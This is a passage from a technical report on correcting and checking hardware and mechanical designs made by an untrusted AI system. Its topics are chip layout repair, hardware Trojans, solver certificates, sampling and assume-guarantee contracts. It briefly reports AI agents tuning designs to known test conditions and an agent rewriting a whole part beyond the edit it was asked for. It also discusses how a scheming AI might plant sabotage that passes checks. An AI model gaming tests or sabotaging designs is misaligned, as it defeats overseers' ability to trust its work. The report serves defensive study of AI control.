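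In PACT, a language model reads the timing reports and chooses an action from a fixed library, such as rerouting a slow connection or copying a gate that drives too many others. The model can't edit the design directly. PACT applies the action to a copy, then checks that the copy opens, is completely routed and meets the other timing rules. It keeps the copy only if the slowest path also improves by more than 0.5 picoseconds, measured against the original timing requirements. Otherwise it discards the copy and records the failure, so faulty edits don't accumulate.

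The researchers compared PACT with DATuner and a free-form Codex agent. DATuner searches automatically for better settings and repeats the whole layout each time. The Codex agent had the same language model, design knowledge and tools as PACT, but not its fixed actions or its rule for accepting edits. The table shows geometric mean gains in maximum clock frequency.

| Method | 27 designs used in development | 8 held-out designs | All 35 |
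|---|---|---|---|
| PACT | 27.70% | 5.70% | 22.30% |
| PACT with fixed rules instead of a language model | 16.78% | 5.54% | 14.11% |
| DATuner | 18.39% | 4.80% | 15.14% |
| Free-form Codex agent | 12.70% | 0.47% | 9.78% |

The overall gain of 22.30 percent overstates PACT's performance, since its developers had used most of the designs to build it. On the eight held-out designs, the language model added almost nothing to the fixed rules. This is encouraging for trusted editing because it suggests that a fairly simple trusted program can do well with a good set of permitted actions and strict checks. PACT was also fast, averaging 36 minutes and 2.6 design-changing actions per design, while DATuner took about four and a half hours.

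PACT doesn't check functional equivalence. Lin and colleagues assume that it holds "by construction", because every action in the library is supposed to preserve the circuit's function. A bug in one of those actions could produce a faster circuit that computes the wrong answer and still passes PACT's checks. A client who didn't trust the original designer should run a separate equivalence check at the end. Some of PACT's actions place and route the whole design again, so its results don't come entirely from local edits.

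### What it costs to harden a finished layout

Other researchers have changed finished chip layouts to make them more secure. The International Symposium on Physical Design (ISPD) ran contests on this in 2022 and 2023, with the aim of stopping a dishonest factory from adding a hardware Trojan, a small malicious circuit, to a chip it had been hired to make. The designers were trusted and the manufacturer was not, which is the reverse of the usual situation in trusted editing, but the contests still give some idea of the penalty for rearranging a layout without changing its function.

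A Trojan needs empty space in the layout, so the 2022 contest treated any stretch of 20 or more empty cell positions as vulnerable. In *Benchmarking Security Closure of Physical Layouts*, Knechtel (2022) told participants that fuller layouts are harder to tamper with, but that filling them makes the timing requirements difficult to meet.

*TroLLoc* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) fills the empty space with extra logic that makes the chip work properly only when it receives a secret key. Two versions of the method reduced the number of empty positions by about 90 percent on average. They increased power by 18.5 and 17.7 percent, and the slowest signals were late by an average of 1.41 and 0.54 percent of a clock cycle. The first version's increase in power ranged from about 1 percent for an encryption circuit that was already three-quarters full to 45 percent for a small processor that was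 half empty. Wang and colleagues placed and routed the circuits again after adding the logic, so a local edit would probably increase power and delay by less.

Smaller changes can add much less overhead. Eslami, Johara and colleagues (2025), in *A Zero-overhead Flow for Security Closure*, move cells at the edge of an empty region sideways towards its middle, and shift them up or down a row only if that stops working. They also reroute sensitive wires on lower layers, where other wires can cover them, and limit the number of wires they reroute in each round. They report negligible overhead in timing, power and area. They say one earlier method often made signals late, and another used more power because it filled the empty space with extra buffers. But they built and optimized each layout themselves first, so the same edits might add more overhead to someone else's layout.

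The 2023 contest, described by Eslami, Knechtel and colleagues (2023) in *Benchmarking Advanced Security Closure of Physical Layouts*, was stricter. Every entry had to keep the circuit's function, meet all timing checks and have no design-rule violations. Half of the score was for security and half for power, performance and area. The organizers then used ECO tools to insert real Trojans. Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues (2025) report in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* that even highly optimized layouts from the four defending teams had some exploitable weaknesses.

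ECO tools therefore help attackers as well as trusted editors, and both need free space. TroLLoc left the layouts between 94 and 99 percent full, which would make both attacks and later corrections difficult. A client has to decide whether it is more worried about tampering at the factory or undiscovered faults in the design.

The ISPD organizers also warn that later optimization can undo earlier security measures if the optimizer does not account for security. A trusted editor should therefore confirm that a correction is still present in the final layout, after all automatic repairs.

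### Regenerating part of a circuit board

On a board, partial regeneration could mean removing all the traces in a region and routing them again. In the motor-drive unit, the editor might remove the suspect memory trace and the ten others in its group. The frozen boundary would include the metal pads at both ends, the ground plane below and the copper on either side. It would also have to include the 25-picosecond skew allowance and a limit on crosstalk with traces outside the region.

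Routing all 11 traces together might avoid some of the folds that the other traces needed after the local edit, but the new routes may not fit in the region.

Like a chip, a board has a netlist, so software can check exactly whether the new copper joins the right pads. Signal timing is harder to check on a board than on a chip. The cells in a chip designer's library come with measured delays, which timing software can add up along every path, whereas a board editor has to obtain suitable models before running a simulation.

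The best available results on AI routing give only a rough idea of how well this would work. Zhang and colleagues' agent produced clean layouts for 40 percent of real boards, but it routed whole boards. A small region has fewer connections to make, which should help, but the agent could not move an obstacle just outside the boundary. To measure partial regeneration directly, researchers could remove a group of traces from a working board, freeze the rest, and test whether the rerouted board meets the original electrical limits.

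### Regenerating part of a mechanical design

Mechanical designs have no netlist or general equivalence check. A CAD program can compare two solids and show where they differ, which is useful outside the edit region, where nothing should have changed. Inside the region the shape is supposed to change, so the comparison can't show whether the new shape meets its requirements. Two brackets with different shapes may both be strong enough. Strength also depends on material, so two brackets with the same shape may not both be strong enough if they are made of different materials.

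The hidden lists in CADEngBench are a partial substitute because they record what each edit must preserve. For the relocated transistor, such a list might contain the hole positions, the space around the connectors, the processor's 98 °C limit and the load on each standoff. A person would have to write the list, and any requirement they left out would go unchecked. A chip's specification can also be incomplete, but it at least defines the correct output for every input it covers.

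Replacing a feature in a CAD model can also break the references that later features make to its faces and edges, even if the new shape is identical. The frozen boundary must therefore include any faces, edges and reference planes that the rest of the model uses, and their positions. It must also preserve the relations between dimensions, which the stripped models in HistCAD often lost during an edit.

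Trusted editors can still borrow PACT's working method. They can regenerate the region on a copy, rebuild the whole model, confirm that nothing outside the region has moved, and recalculate the tolerances, temperatures and loads. If any check fails, they discard the copy and return to the last version that passed. The client can also prepare for later changes by asking for unused mounting points in the housing or unconnected pads on the board, as chip designers do with spare cells. These would make the unit a little larger or more expensive, and they would help only if they were near the part that needed correcting.

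## Whether an edited design can be trusted

Suppose a trusted editor has re-solved or regenerated part of the motor-drive unit, and the edited design passes every check. The client might then argue that it is safe to build, for five reasons:

1. The fault was in the item that the reviewer flagged.
2. The constraints say everything that matters about the design.
3. Any solution that satisfies the constraints is harmless, whatever program found it.
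4. The checks would reveal any failure that matters.
5. The parts that nobody edited are acceptable.

If all five premises are true, the conclusion follows. But any of them can be false even when the trusted editor makes no mistakes.

### Is the fault in the flagged item?

Values that are each acceptable can combine to cause a fault. Suppose a voltage regulator on the board can supply 2.0 amperes. The processor can draw up to 0.9 amperes, the memory chip 0.5, a communications chip 0.4 and a motor sensor 0.3. Each chip stays within its own rating, but together they can draw 2.1 amperes, at which point the supply voltage sags and the processor misreads the memory. A reviewer who sees these errors in a prototype will probably blame the suspect memory trace. The trusted editor could then reroute the trace perfectly without fixing the fault.

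Nobody can review every combination of values, since even a design with 100 values has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. It is more practical to review the budget for each quantity that several parts share, such as supply current, mass or the gap under the lid. The editor lists everything that contributes to the budget and recalculates the total from the manufacturers' figures. The motor-drive unit might have a dozen such budgets, and adding up just one of them would reveal the overloaded regulator. The review has to include budgets that the edit doesn't affect, since the fault may be unrelated to the edit.

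This works only for budgets that somebody thinks of, but it addresses a real weakness of looking for odd items. In *Needle in a Haystack* (Beckwith, Naicker and colleagues, 2021), one team secretly weakened a 3D-printed bracket by altering some of its printing files. A second team, working without the original model, found 50 of the 60 altered files among 4,320. The ten it missed all had the same change throughout, so no part of the file stood out. Earlier research had found this kind of change the easiest to notice in a finished part, so measuring the whole can reveal a fault that is hard to see in the details.

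### Do the constraints say what matters?

The constraints in an edit can come from three places, and they don't deserve equal trust.

| Source of the constraint | Example | How the editor should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements from the client or a manufacturer | The processor must stay at or below 98 °C | Enforce it, after confirming that the figure applies to this product |
| Rules stored in the untrusted design | The heat sink must be 13.4 mm taller than the standoffs | Look for an independent reason to keep it |
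| Patterns in the untrusted design's shape | Two slots have the same width, so they should stay equal | Treat it as a guess until an engineer confirms it |

An editor has to infer constraints when the untrusted AI system delivers a static model, which records a shape without the dimensions and steps that produced it. *From Static Models to Editable CAD* (Lee, Lee and Kang, 2026) describes a program that recovers editable parameters from such models. Geometry software first measures the part's holes, faces and distances. A language model, which supplies none of the measurements, then sorts the dimensions into those a designer should be able to change, those that should stay constant and those that should depend on others. Fixed rules turn this classification into an adjustable model.

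For an assembly, the geometry software also lists the places where parts could be joined, such as holes with matching diameters. The language model picks out the real joints, and the program links dimensions across them. The program then varies each adjustable dimension until the parts no longer fit together, and limits the dimension to the range in which they fit.

Lee and colleagues tested the program on parts of a robot arm. In 25 runs on five parts, the rebuilt shapes overlapped the originals by an average of 0.984 out of 1. They also show 28 configurations of the assembled arm with different dimensions, and in all of them the joints held and the parts did not collide.

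But a shape doesn't fully determine what its designer intended. The gap in a two-pronged fork can be its own dimension, or it can be the space left between prongs of a given thickness. Both descriptions produce the same fork, but they allow different edits. The researchers chose four dimensions, including two such gaps, that the language model had made independently adjustable in only 1 of 20 runs. When they described what each dimension was for, the model made them independently adjustable in 19 of 20. The model's decisions also varied even when its instructions stayed the same. On average, two runs on the same part shared only 61 to 71 percent of the dimensions that either had selected, although some of the differences came from describing the same dimension in different ways.

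A recovered constraint also preserves the original designer's choices, including any mistakes. When someone thickens a tab, the program widens the matching slot by the same amount to keep the original clearance. Suppose an untrusted designer gave a 10.0 mm tab a 10.6 mm slot, although the joint needed a 10.1 mm one. If a trusted editor thickens the tab to 12.0 mm, the slot becomes 12.6 mm, and the joint is as loose as before. Lee and colleagues did not test a faulty design, but this result follows because their program treats the source shape as correct. The program's checks on the assembly cover fit and movement but not loads, and by default they vary one dimension at a time.

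A recovered model can also lack constraints it needs. In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to turn 11 static models into editable ones. Six of the results were valid solids, and 52 of 60 dimension changes to those six worked. In one failure, deepening the housing closed the openings of holes that should have changed with it.

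Lists of explicit requirements can be incomplete too. When GPT-6 Astra designed 12 parts and mechanisms from written descriptions, all 12 satisfied every listed requirement, but Zou and colleagues still found missing mechanical connections and gaps between structures that should have joined. Nobody had listed these connections as requirements, presumably because any engineer would take them for granted.

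The best remedy is for trusted engineers to write the constraints before they see the untrusted design, and for someone else to look for omissions. The client can then lock the list so that the untrusted AI system can't weaken it. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, describes a software project that worked this way. AI agents wrote all the code and proofs but were not supposed to change a specification after its review. One important specification failed four of its six reviews, although the project's automated tool had reported complete success every time. Philipp also notes that a "wrong specification can be frozen", so locking the list doesn't make it correct.

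### Is the solver's choice harmless?

A client can use an untrusted solver to find new dimensions, because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A small trusted program substitutes the proposed values into the client's constraints and rejects the answer if any constraint fails. The program has to read the constraints from the client's own list. One solver that Philipp tested ignored some of its input commands, then produced a valid proof about a different problem.

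The solver can still choose among many designs that pass this check. Take the 2.0 mm board, with an average gap of at least 0.28 mm and a heat sink 13 to 14 mm taller than the standoffs. Suppose the housing stays the same, the standoffs can be shortened by at most 0.10 mm, and heights come in steps of 0.01 mm. There are then 363 valid combinations of standoff and heat sink, and all of them meet the temperature limits if the transistor keeps its original switching setting. An untrusted solver could choose the combination that is worst for a property nobody listed.

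The client can reduce this discretion by fixing an objective in advance. Suppose each millimetre of change carries a penalty of 1 for shorter standoffs, 3 for a shorter heat sink and 10 for a taller housing. Call the three changes s, k and h. The solver must find the lowest total penalty, s + 3k + 10h, subject to

s + k + h ≥ 0.18 and s ≤ 0.10,

where none of the changes can be negative. It answers that the standoffs should lose 0.10 mm and the heat sink 0.08 mm, for a penalty of 0.34.

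Substitution shows that this answer is valid, but not that it is the best. To show that it is the best, the solver has to supply a certificate, which is extra information that lets a checker confirm the claim without repeating the search. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) uses the greatest common divisor as an example. Suppose a program answers that 18 is the largest number that divides both 252 and 198, and gives the equation 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18 as the certificate. A checker confirms that 18 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. The equation implies that any number that divides both must also divide 18, so none can be larger than 18.

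For the board, the certificate consists of two multipliers, 3 for the gap constraint and 2 for the standoff limit. With these, the checker can rewrite the penalty as

s + 3k + 10h = 3(s + k + h) − 2s + 7h ≥ 3 × 0.18 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.34.

No repair can therefore have a penalty below 0.34. The penalty is 0.34 only if s is 0.10, h is 0 and k is 0.08, so the optimum is unique. If the heat sink and housing had the same penalty, the solver could divide the last 0.08 mm between them in any way, and the client would need another rule to break the tie.

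*Helly systems and certificates in optimization* (2021) notes that checking a certificate for a linear problem like this one is much simpler than running a sophisticated optimization algorithm. Curved constraints are harder, since similar certificates may show only that no nearby design is better. Partial regeneration is harder still, because there are so many possible structures that proving one is the best is rarely feasible. The designer of the new structure therefore keeps some discretion. A unique optimum can also be a poor design if the objective is poor, as with a least-change objective that leaves no margin.

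Certificates matter because established solvers make mistakes. Philipp found that the solver clasp could report an optimum when a better solution existed. Three existing proof checkers accepted proofs of false claims, so checkers need to be verified too. Philipp's project built two separate checkers for clasp's answers and proved both correct. They accepted certificates for 15,662 of 15,693 runs, and producing the certificates added about 16 percent to the solving time. The runs were on logic problems, and nothing comparable exists for a general simulation of heat or stress.

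The project also attacked its own defenses. Its verified checker for logic proofs rejected every false certificate, but the ordinary software around the checkers had six gaps. One let a checker print that it had accepted a proof it had rejected. The client should therefore run the checker and store the constraints where the untrusted AI system can't change either.

### Would the checks reveal the failures that matter?

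A simulation can run normally and still contain bad physics. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested how well language models write simulations of mechanical systems. In 9.9 percent of tasks on average, the eight best open-weight models wrote a simulation that the solver could not complete. In another 17.1 percent, they wrote one that ran but contained physical errors that were hard to detect. These hidden errors are more dangerous in trusted editing than failed runs, because a weak AI editor could approve a bad design based on its own faulty simulation.

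Two simulations made separately can reveal such errors when their results differ. The same study found that the best proprietary model uncovered about as many human errors in the tasks and reference solutions as it made itself on two of the difficulty levels. But Philipp warns that separate runs of one AI model may share blind spots, so the second simulation should come from a different model or a person.

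A check may also measure the wrong thing. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) describes how corrupted training data can make a language model produce inferior circuits that may still pass standard functional checks. Such a circuit may be too slow even though its outputs are correct.

Designers often overlook conditions that a product will meet in use. One study reviewed in *Direct Testimony of George Apostolakis* (1983) attributed 36 percent of 490 failures in nuclear power plants to design errors, and unforeseen conditions were the largest single cause of those errors. Apostolakis and two colleagues reached a similar conclusion from reports at two reactors and 100 other design errors. Failure to foresee the environment accounted for nearly as many reports as all mistakes in operating procedures. Tests written by people who share the designer's assumptions will probably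 leave out the same conditions.

Physical prototypes avoid errors in the simulation, but testing only a few reveals little about rare faults. When the trusted editor thickened the board without any other repair, the heat sink touched the lid in 14 percent of units. The chance that ten prototypes of that design would all fit is 0.86¹⁰, or about 22 percent. Even if all ten pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Engineers can learn more from ten units by building some of them from parts at the limits of their tolerances.

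Testers can also measure the margin by increasing the load or temperature until something fails. A pass at the rated load shows only that the unit survived that load. If the AI system that made the design is untrusted, the client should choose some of the test conditions after the design is final. Otherwise the system could tune the design to them, as the agents in CADAgentBench did.

### Is the rest of the design acceptable?

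The reviewer may not have closely examined the parts that stay the same. A client can test them by independent re-derivation, in which an engineer receives the requirements for an unflagged part, but not the AI system's answer, and works out the value. For example, the engineer might calculate how wide a copper track must be to carry the motor current before looking at the width in the design. A difference doesn't prove that the design is wrong, since the AI system may have found a better answer, but someone has to explain the difference.

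One large check of this kind took place in the US nuclear industry. In September 1981 regulators licensed Unit 1 of the Diablo Canyon plant in California for low-power testing. Six days later, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Evaluation Report related to the operation of Diablo Canyon* (1983), the plant's owner reported an error. Units 1 and 2 were mirror images, and someone had used a drawing of Unit 2 to analyze how equipment and pipes in part of Unit 1 would withstand an earthquake.

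The Commission suspended the license and ordered an independent check of the design. It then reviewed the qualifications and financial independence of the proposed checkers. The owner also set up its own program, which at first used samples. In early 1982 it widened that program to the earthquake design of every safety-related structure, system and component, partly because of what the independent checkers had found. Most of the later changes to the plant came from the wider program.

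Individual samples could reveal specific problems. The Independent Design Verification Program's *Program Resolution Report* on one run of piping describes a revised analysis that included two valves and did not treat two supports as rigid. The revised analysis resolved all the checkers' concerns, but they kept the item open until they could verify the modifications in the plant.

Sampling is much better at exposing widespread carelessness than at finding one planted fault. Suppose the motor-drive unit has 200 unflagged items and an engineer re-derives 20 of them, chosen at random. If ten items are faulty, the sample has about a 66 percent chance of including at least one. If only one is faulty, the chance is 10 percent, and the engineer would have to re-derive 180 items to raise it to 90 percent.

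How the engineer chooses the sample also matters. The Diablo Canyon checkers used judgment and emphasized complex designs because they assumed errors were most likely there. Apostolakis objected that managers might have recognized the complex problems and assigned them accordingly, so the results might not apply to the rest of the plant. An untrusted AI system is another reason to choose at random, because it might predict which parts an expert would pick. A sensible compromise is to re-derive everything that could injure someone, recalculate all the shared budgets, and sample the remaining items at random after the design is final. If the sample reveals a fault, the client should widen the search, as the owner of Diablo Canyon did.

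Restoring margin gives some protection against faults that nobody finds. In the original motor-drive unit, an unexpected 2 W from the transistor would use up the processor's whole margin. If the editor limits the processor's own power to 4 W instead of 5 W, its temperature becomes

50 + 1.5 × 10 + 6 × 4 = 89 °C.

The processor can now tolerate an extra 6 W from the transistor, though the transistor's own limit allows only 3.5 W. The control software may run more slowly as a result. Extra margin helps when a fault gradually uses up a budget, but not when a connection is missing or a circuit shuts the unit down on a hidden signal.

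### Direct tests against sabotage

Independent re-derivation, safety margins and prototype testing are established ways to catch honest mistakes. How well they work against an AI system that expects them is largely a matter of argument, because few researchers have tested defenses under conditions close to trusted editing. Researchers have shown that a physical design can be sabotaged. In *dr0wned* (2016), a malicious change to the design file for one printed part led to the destruction of the machine that used it.

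Defenders got the best results when they had a trustworthy reference to compare against. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a search for small differences between finished chips and their design files. Using electron microscope images of the chips, the researchers found 37 of 40 differences, with only 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. The method can catch changes made by a dishonest factory, but it would miss a fault added by a dishonest designer, because the chip would match the design file.

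The defenders in Beckwith and colleagues' study had no trusted original, but they had thousands of files for the same bracket, nearly all of them sound. A client with a single motor-drive design has no such collection to compare it with. Knechtel and colleagues describe defended chip layouts that kept some exploitable weaknesses. These layouts are closer to the client's case in one respect, because their many cells compete for space and time, but their designers were honest.

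None of these experiments asked a trusted editor to correct a flagged item in a sabotaged machine or board and then counted the faults that remained. For boards, such an experiment could use the software presented in *An Automated Framework for Board-level Trojan Benchmarking* (2020), which generates large numbers of circuit-board designs with malicious circuits in them and is intended especially for cases where the board's design is untrusted. Researchers could give editors a mixture of sound and sabotaged boards, flag one item on each, and measure how often the edited board was safe. They would also need to count the new faults the edits introduced, since Zou and colleagues found that correcting one problem in a CAD model can create others.

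### A wrong load that passes every check

Suppose the motor-drive unit hangs from a bracket on a moving machine. The design file gives the largest force on the bracket as 86 newtons. The untrusted AI system calculated this from the unit's mass of 875 g, assuming that the machine never accelerates it at more than ten times gravitational acceleration. During an emergency stop, the acceleration is actually thirty times gravitational acceleration, which produces a force of 258 newtons.

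A reviewer flags a sharp corner in the bracket, where a crack might start. The trusted editor regenerates the bracket with a rounded corner and makes it strong enough to hold 172 newtons, twice the stated load of 86 newtons. The screw holes line up and the mass is within budget. Two independent simulations agree about the bracket's strength, and a prototype holds 172 newtons. Another engineer re-derives the size of the mounting bolts from the same stated load and finds them adequate. But the first emergency stop puts 258 newtons on the bracket, one and a half times the highest load anyone has tested, and it may break.

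The editor did remove a weakness, and every check was correct for the load it used. The mistake at Diablo Canyon was similar, since a calculation that starts from the wrong drawing gives the wrong answer even if it contains no errors. A safety factor of at least 3 might have saved the bracket, but nobody had a reason to choose one that large.

Whether the client could have caught the error depends on where the 86 newtons came from. If the figure appeared only in the untrusted design, an editor who traced each constraint to its source would have found that no trusted person had approved it. If the client's engineers supplied it by mistake, the editor would have traced it to a trusted source and stopped there. A trusted designer given the same figure would have made an equally weak bracket. To find the error, someone would have had to attach an accelerometer to the machine and trigger an emergency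 stop.

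## When replacing the design is better than editing it

Replacing a design with one from a trusted designer removes more of what the client has reason to doubt than editing it does, but the trusted designer may only be able to make something heavier, slower or less efficient. The client can choose how much to replace.

### Three scales of deferring

| What the client replaces | Example in the motor-drive unit | What the untrusted design still dictates |
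|---|---|---|
| One module | The heat sink and its clip | The available height, the airflow and the amount of heat |
| One subsystem | The power stage, made up of the transistor, its control circuit, the heat sink and the clip | The space on the board, the supply voltage, the control signals and how much heat the processor can tolerate |
| The whole design | The company's previous motor drive | Nothing |

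Replacing a single tightly coupled part is still an edit to the design. Suppose a trusted engineer deletes the suspect memory trace and draws a new one. Like an edited trace, the new one must join the same two pads, match the delays of ten other traces and keep its distance from its neighbours. If the engineer draws it 8 mm too long, its signal arrives about 55 picoseconds late, just as it would with an edited trace of that length.

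A larger replacement can be easier to fit. The client could replace the processor, the memory chip and all the traces between them with a ready-made computer module, a small board that carries both chips. The tight timing limits would then apply only inside the module, whose supplier has already met them. The rest of the unit would have to provide power, cooling, space and some slower signals. The module might cost more or be too tall, but far fewer untrusted values would constrain it. It is therefore best to divide a design where few strong dependencies cross the boundary, even if that means replacing more of it.

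### Assume-guarantee contracts

A trusted engineer who designs a replacement separately needs a complete description of that boundary. An assume-guarantee contract lists what a module's designer may assume about its surroundings and what the module must deliver in return. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) likens such contracts to component datasheets, which state the performance a component will deliver under given conditions.

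This is a contract for the heat sink and its clip, with the original 1.6 mm board:

| The designer may assume | The heat sink and clip must |
|---|---|
| The transistor gives off at most 12 W, including any extra heat it produces as it warms up | Keep the transistor at or below 110 °C |
| The processor gives off at most 5 W | Let the transistor warm the processor by at most 18 °C |
| The surroundings are at or below 50 °C | Work in the unit's closed housing |
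| The board, standoffs, transistor and housing keep their present heights | Have a heat sink between 23.0 and 23.6 mm tall, with a tolerance of ±0.10 mm |

The temperature limits convert into thermal resistances that an engineer can design for. The processor's 5 W warms the transistor by 7.5 °C, so

R₁₁ ≤ (110 − 50 − 7.5) / 12 ≈ 4.37 K/W
R₁₂ ≤ 18 / 12 = 1.5 K/W.

The untrusted heat sink meets both limits, with values of 4 and 1.5. Cutting it to 23.0 mm would keep its height within the allowed range but raise R₁₂ to 1.52, so it would fail. A trusted designer who wants a shorter heat sink needs a better fin shape.

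*Pacti* (Incer, Badithela et al., 2023) defines a contract as a pair (A, G) of assumptions and guarantees. A component fulfils the contract if G holds in every environment that satisfies A. A new contract "refines" an old one, and can therefore replace it, if it allows every environment the old one allowed and guarantees at least as much in those environments. A stock heat sink that keeps the transistor below 110 °C at 15 W in surroundings of 60 °C would therefore satisfy the first temperature requirement, though it would still have to meet the others.

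Another operation, the "quotient", calculates the contract for a missing component from the requirements on the whole system and the contract for everything else. The heat sink's maximum height is a simple example. The housing leaves 40.0 − 10.0 − 1.6 − 4.5 = 23.9 mm for the heat sink and the gap. The gap must average at least 0.28 mm, so the heat sink can be at most 23.62 mm tall. Incer and colleagues describe Pacti, software that performs such calculations for large sets of linear inequalities. The client can then give the resulting contract to a trusted designer who has never seen the rest of the product. The client knows in advance that the new component will work with the rest, provided that the contracts are complete and both sides fulfil them.

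Contracts can also help a client decide what to replace. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) diagnoses a failure by finding the component whose contract fails. If the transistor overheats while giving off 11 W, the heat sink is at fault. If it gives off 15 W, a new heat sink made to the same contract may not help, because one that only just met the contract would let the transistor reach about 123 °C. The client therefore has to check both that the untrusted remainder satisfies the assumptions and that the trusted part delivers its guarantees.

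### When a contract isn't enough

Heat creates a circular dependency that contracts handle badly. The heat sink keeps the transistor below 110 °C only if the transistor gives off at most 12 W, and the transistor may stay within that limit only if it remains below 110 °C. Pacti does not combine two contracts when each one's assumptions depend on the other's output. One solution is to replace the whole power stage, so that the dependency lies inside a single module. Another is to add a trusted temperature sensor that switches the transistor off at 110 °C.

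A more common problem is a side effect that nobody wrote down. The heat-sink contract, for example, doesn't limit mass. Suppose the old aluminium heat sink weighs 130 g and a trusted designer replaces it with one of the same shape in copper, which conducts heat better. The new heat sink would meet every temperature and height limit, but it would weigh about 430 g and bring the unit to about 1,175 g, over its 900 g limit.

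The contract leaves out electrical noise too. A thin insulating pad separates the transistor from the heat sink, and the two metal surfaces act as a capacitor. With a capacitance of 50 picofarads, a voltage that changes by 48 V in 20 nanoseconds drives a current of

50 × 10⁻¹² × 48 / (20 × 10⁻⁹) = 0.12 A

into the heat sink. A designer who halves the pad's thickness to improve cooling doubles the capacitance, and so doubles this current. The heat sink can then spread noise to circuits that the contract never mentioned.

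The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 shows how an unwritten assumption can make a proven module fail in a new design. The rocket's navigation unit came from the older Ariane 4. The inquiry board's findings, which Eachus quotes in a programmers' newsgroup, explain that the unit had no protection against one value, related to horizontal velocity, becoming too large. Ariane 4's trajectory kept that value within limits for the first 40 seconds of flight, but Ariane 5's did not. According to BTW Media, the value no longer fitted into the 16 bits reserved for it, and the unit shut down. An identical backup unit failed within about one data cycle of it. The unit's specification had left out the Ariane 5 trajectory, and important tests had used simulated outputs in place of the real units. A trusted module therefore needs to be checked again for each new design.

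AI models can help look for such omissions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests using them to draft contracts and point out missing assumptions, but advises against trusting them to validate the result. This advice matters even more if the model that drafts the contract also made the suspect design. For example, the minimum height in the heat-sink contract comes from an airflow rule that appears only in the untrusted file. If the rule is wrong, the trusted heat sink will be taller than it needs to be.

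### Editing and creating in CADEngBench

Deferring also assumes that the trusted designer can make an acceptable part from scratch. The best direct comparison of editing and creation is CADEngBench, in which Singh and colleagues had eight AI models do both for the same 300 parts. The edits succeeded 59.3 to 72.3 percent of the time, but only 5.0 to 30.0 percent of the new parts were valid solids that met all the requirements the evaluators could check.

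The researchers also compared the two tasks part by part. Here a new part passed if it behaved correctly as the evaluators varied one parameter. This gave 2,330 cases in which both results could count:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Passed only the edit | 1,071 |
| Passed only the new part | 231 |
| Passed both | 468 |
| Failed both | 560 |

When only editing or only replacement succeeded, it was editing more than four times out of five. But for 141 of the parts, the model only had to choose the right number from a list of editable numbers and change it. Among these parts, edits to a single independent body succeeded in 247 of 248 cases. When the part's construction involved joining, cutting or several bodies, the success rate fell to between 40.2 and 45.8 percent. Editing therefore has the smallest advantage on the coupled designs where a client most needs help.

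A new part can also contain a fault that appears only when the part is resized. One model wrote a program for a flange, a disk with a ring of bolt holes and a cone in the middle. It mistakenly tied the base of the cone and the circle of bolt holes to the flange's radius. The program rebuilt the part at every radius tested, and every stress simulation ran normally. But at the smallest radius the stress was 3.43 megapascals, three times the 1.15 megapascals in the reference part. A client who tested the replacement at only one size could accept it, and an editor who later changed the radius would weaken it without warning.

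These results cover single parts with one attempt each, by models that used little or no step-by-step reasoning. Those models have since been superseded, but their scores are still relevant because a client may well choose an older, weaker model as its trusted editor. The source designs were sound, so the edit scores measure whether a model can make a requested change, not whether it can make a sabotaged part safe.

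### Later scores

Later tests don't show whether creating a part or editing one is easier, because the two tasks are scored on different scales. On CADGenBench, according to *CAD Generation · Agent Research Primer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.405 for parts created from drawings and 0.629 for edits, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.351 and 0.635. CADGenBench's *Metrics* explains that a model can earn up to 0.4 for an edit by returning the file unchanged, since most of the part is already right. In one task, three models had to make a hexagonal boss 1 mm shorter, and each scored 0.4, with no credit for the change itself.

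Chen and colleagues report the reverse order for September's models, with a best average score of 55.48 percent for creating a part from text and 44.37 percent for creating one and then editing it. But the lower score doesn't show that editing is harder, because the combined task required two good models of the part without a starting file. *BenchCAD* did find in May that models were weakest at editing, and Claude Fable 5.2's recent gains suggest that the newest models have become much better at creating parts.

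Creating parts that fit together is harder. Zou and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra make three sets of parts from drawings. One set fitted together, one had overlapping parts, and one could not be assembled because it had missing features and wrong dimensions. GPT-6 Astra also turned 11 static models into editable ones, but only four were valid and survived all ten test edits. A client should therefore be more cautious about replacing a subsystem with an AI model's work than about replacing a simple part.

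An editor may also replace a design without anyone deciding to. In an example from the *Primer*, an AI agent had to reduce the number of blades on an impeller from seven to five. It first tried to delete the blades directly, but the operation timed out, so it wrote a new program for the whole impeller. The *Primer* warns that rebuilding this way is more likely to alter features that should have stayed the same. This is a reason to check for changes outside the edit region even after a very small correction.

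### Comparing the expected costs

The choice between editing and deferring depends on four factors, the first of which is how long the work takes. For Autodesk's *neuralCAD Edit*, a test of CAD editing, designers requested edits that they expected to take 2, 5 or 10 minutes. GPT-6 Astra took between 23 minutes and 3 hours 17 minutes to design each part or mechanism from a written description. These times exclude the client's independent checks, which could easily take longer than the drawing.

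Deferring can sacrifice performance, because the trusted design may be heavier or less efficient. Under both options, the trusted designer can make mistakes. In human reviews of the Autodesk edits, Perrett, Bouchard and McCarthy (2026) found that the best model's acceptance rate was 53 percentage points below the CAD experts' rate. The *Primer* gives the rates as 25 percent for GPT-5.2 and 78 percent for the experts, so reviewers rejected more than a fifth of the experts' edits too. A planted fault may also remain in any part of the untrusted design that the client keeps.

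Let W be the cost of the work and L the value of the lost performance. Let q be the chance that a trusted designer's mistake gets past the checks, and F the cost if it does. Let s be the chance that a planted fault remains, and S the cost of the harm it would do. Deferring has the lower expected cost if

W_defer + L + q_defer F + s_defer S < W_edit + q_edit F + s_edit S.

The table applies this to the motor-drive unit. All the figures are invented for illustration, with F at $200,000 and S at $5 million.

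| Option | Work | Lost performance | Trusted designer's mistakes | Remaining sabotage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
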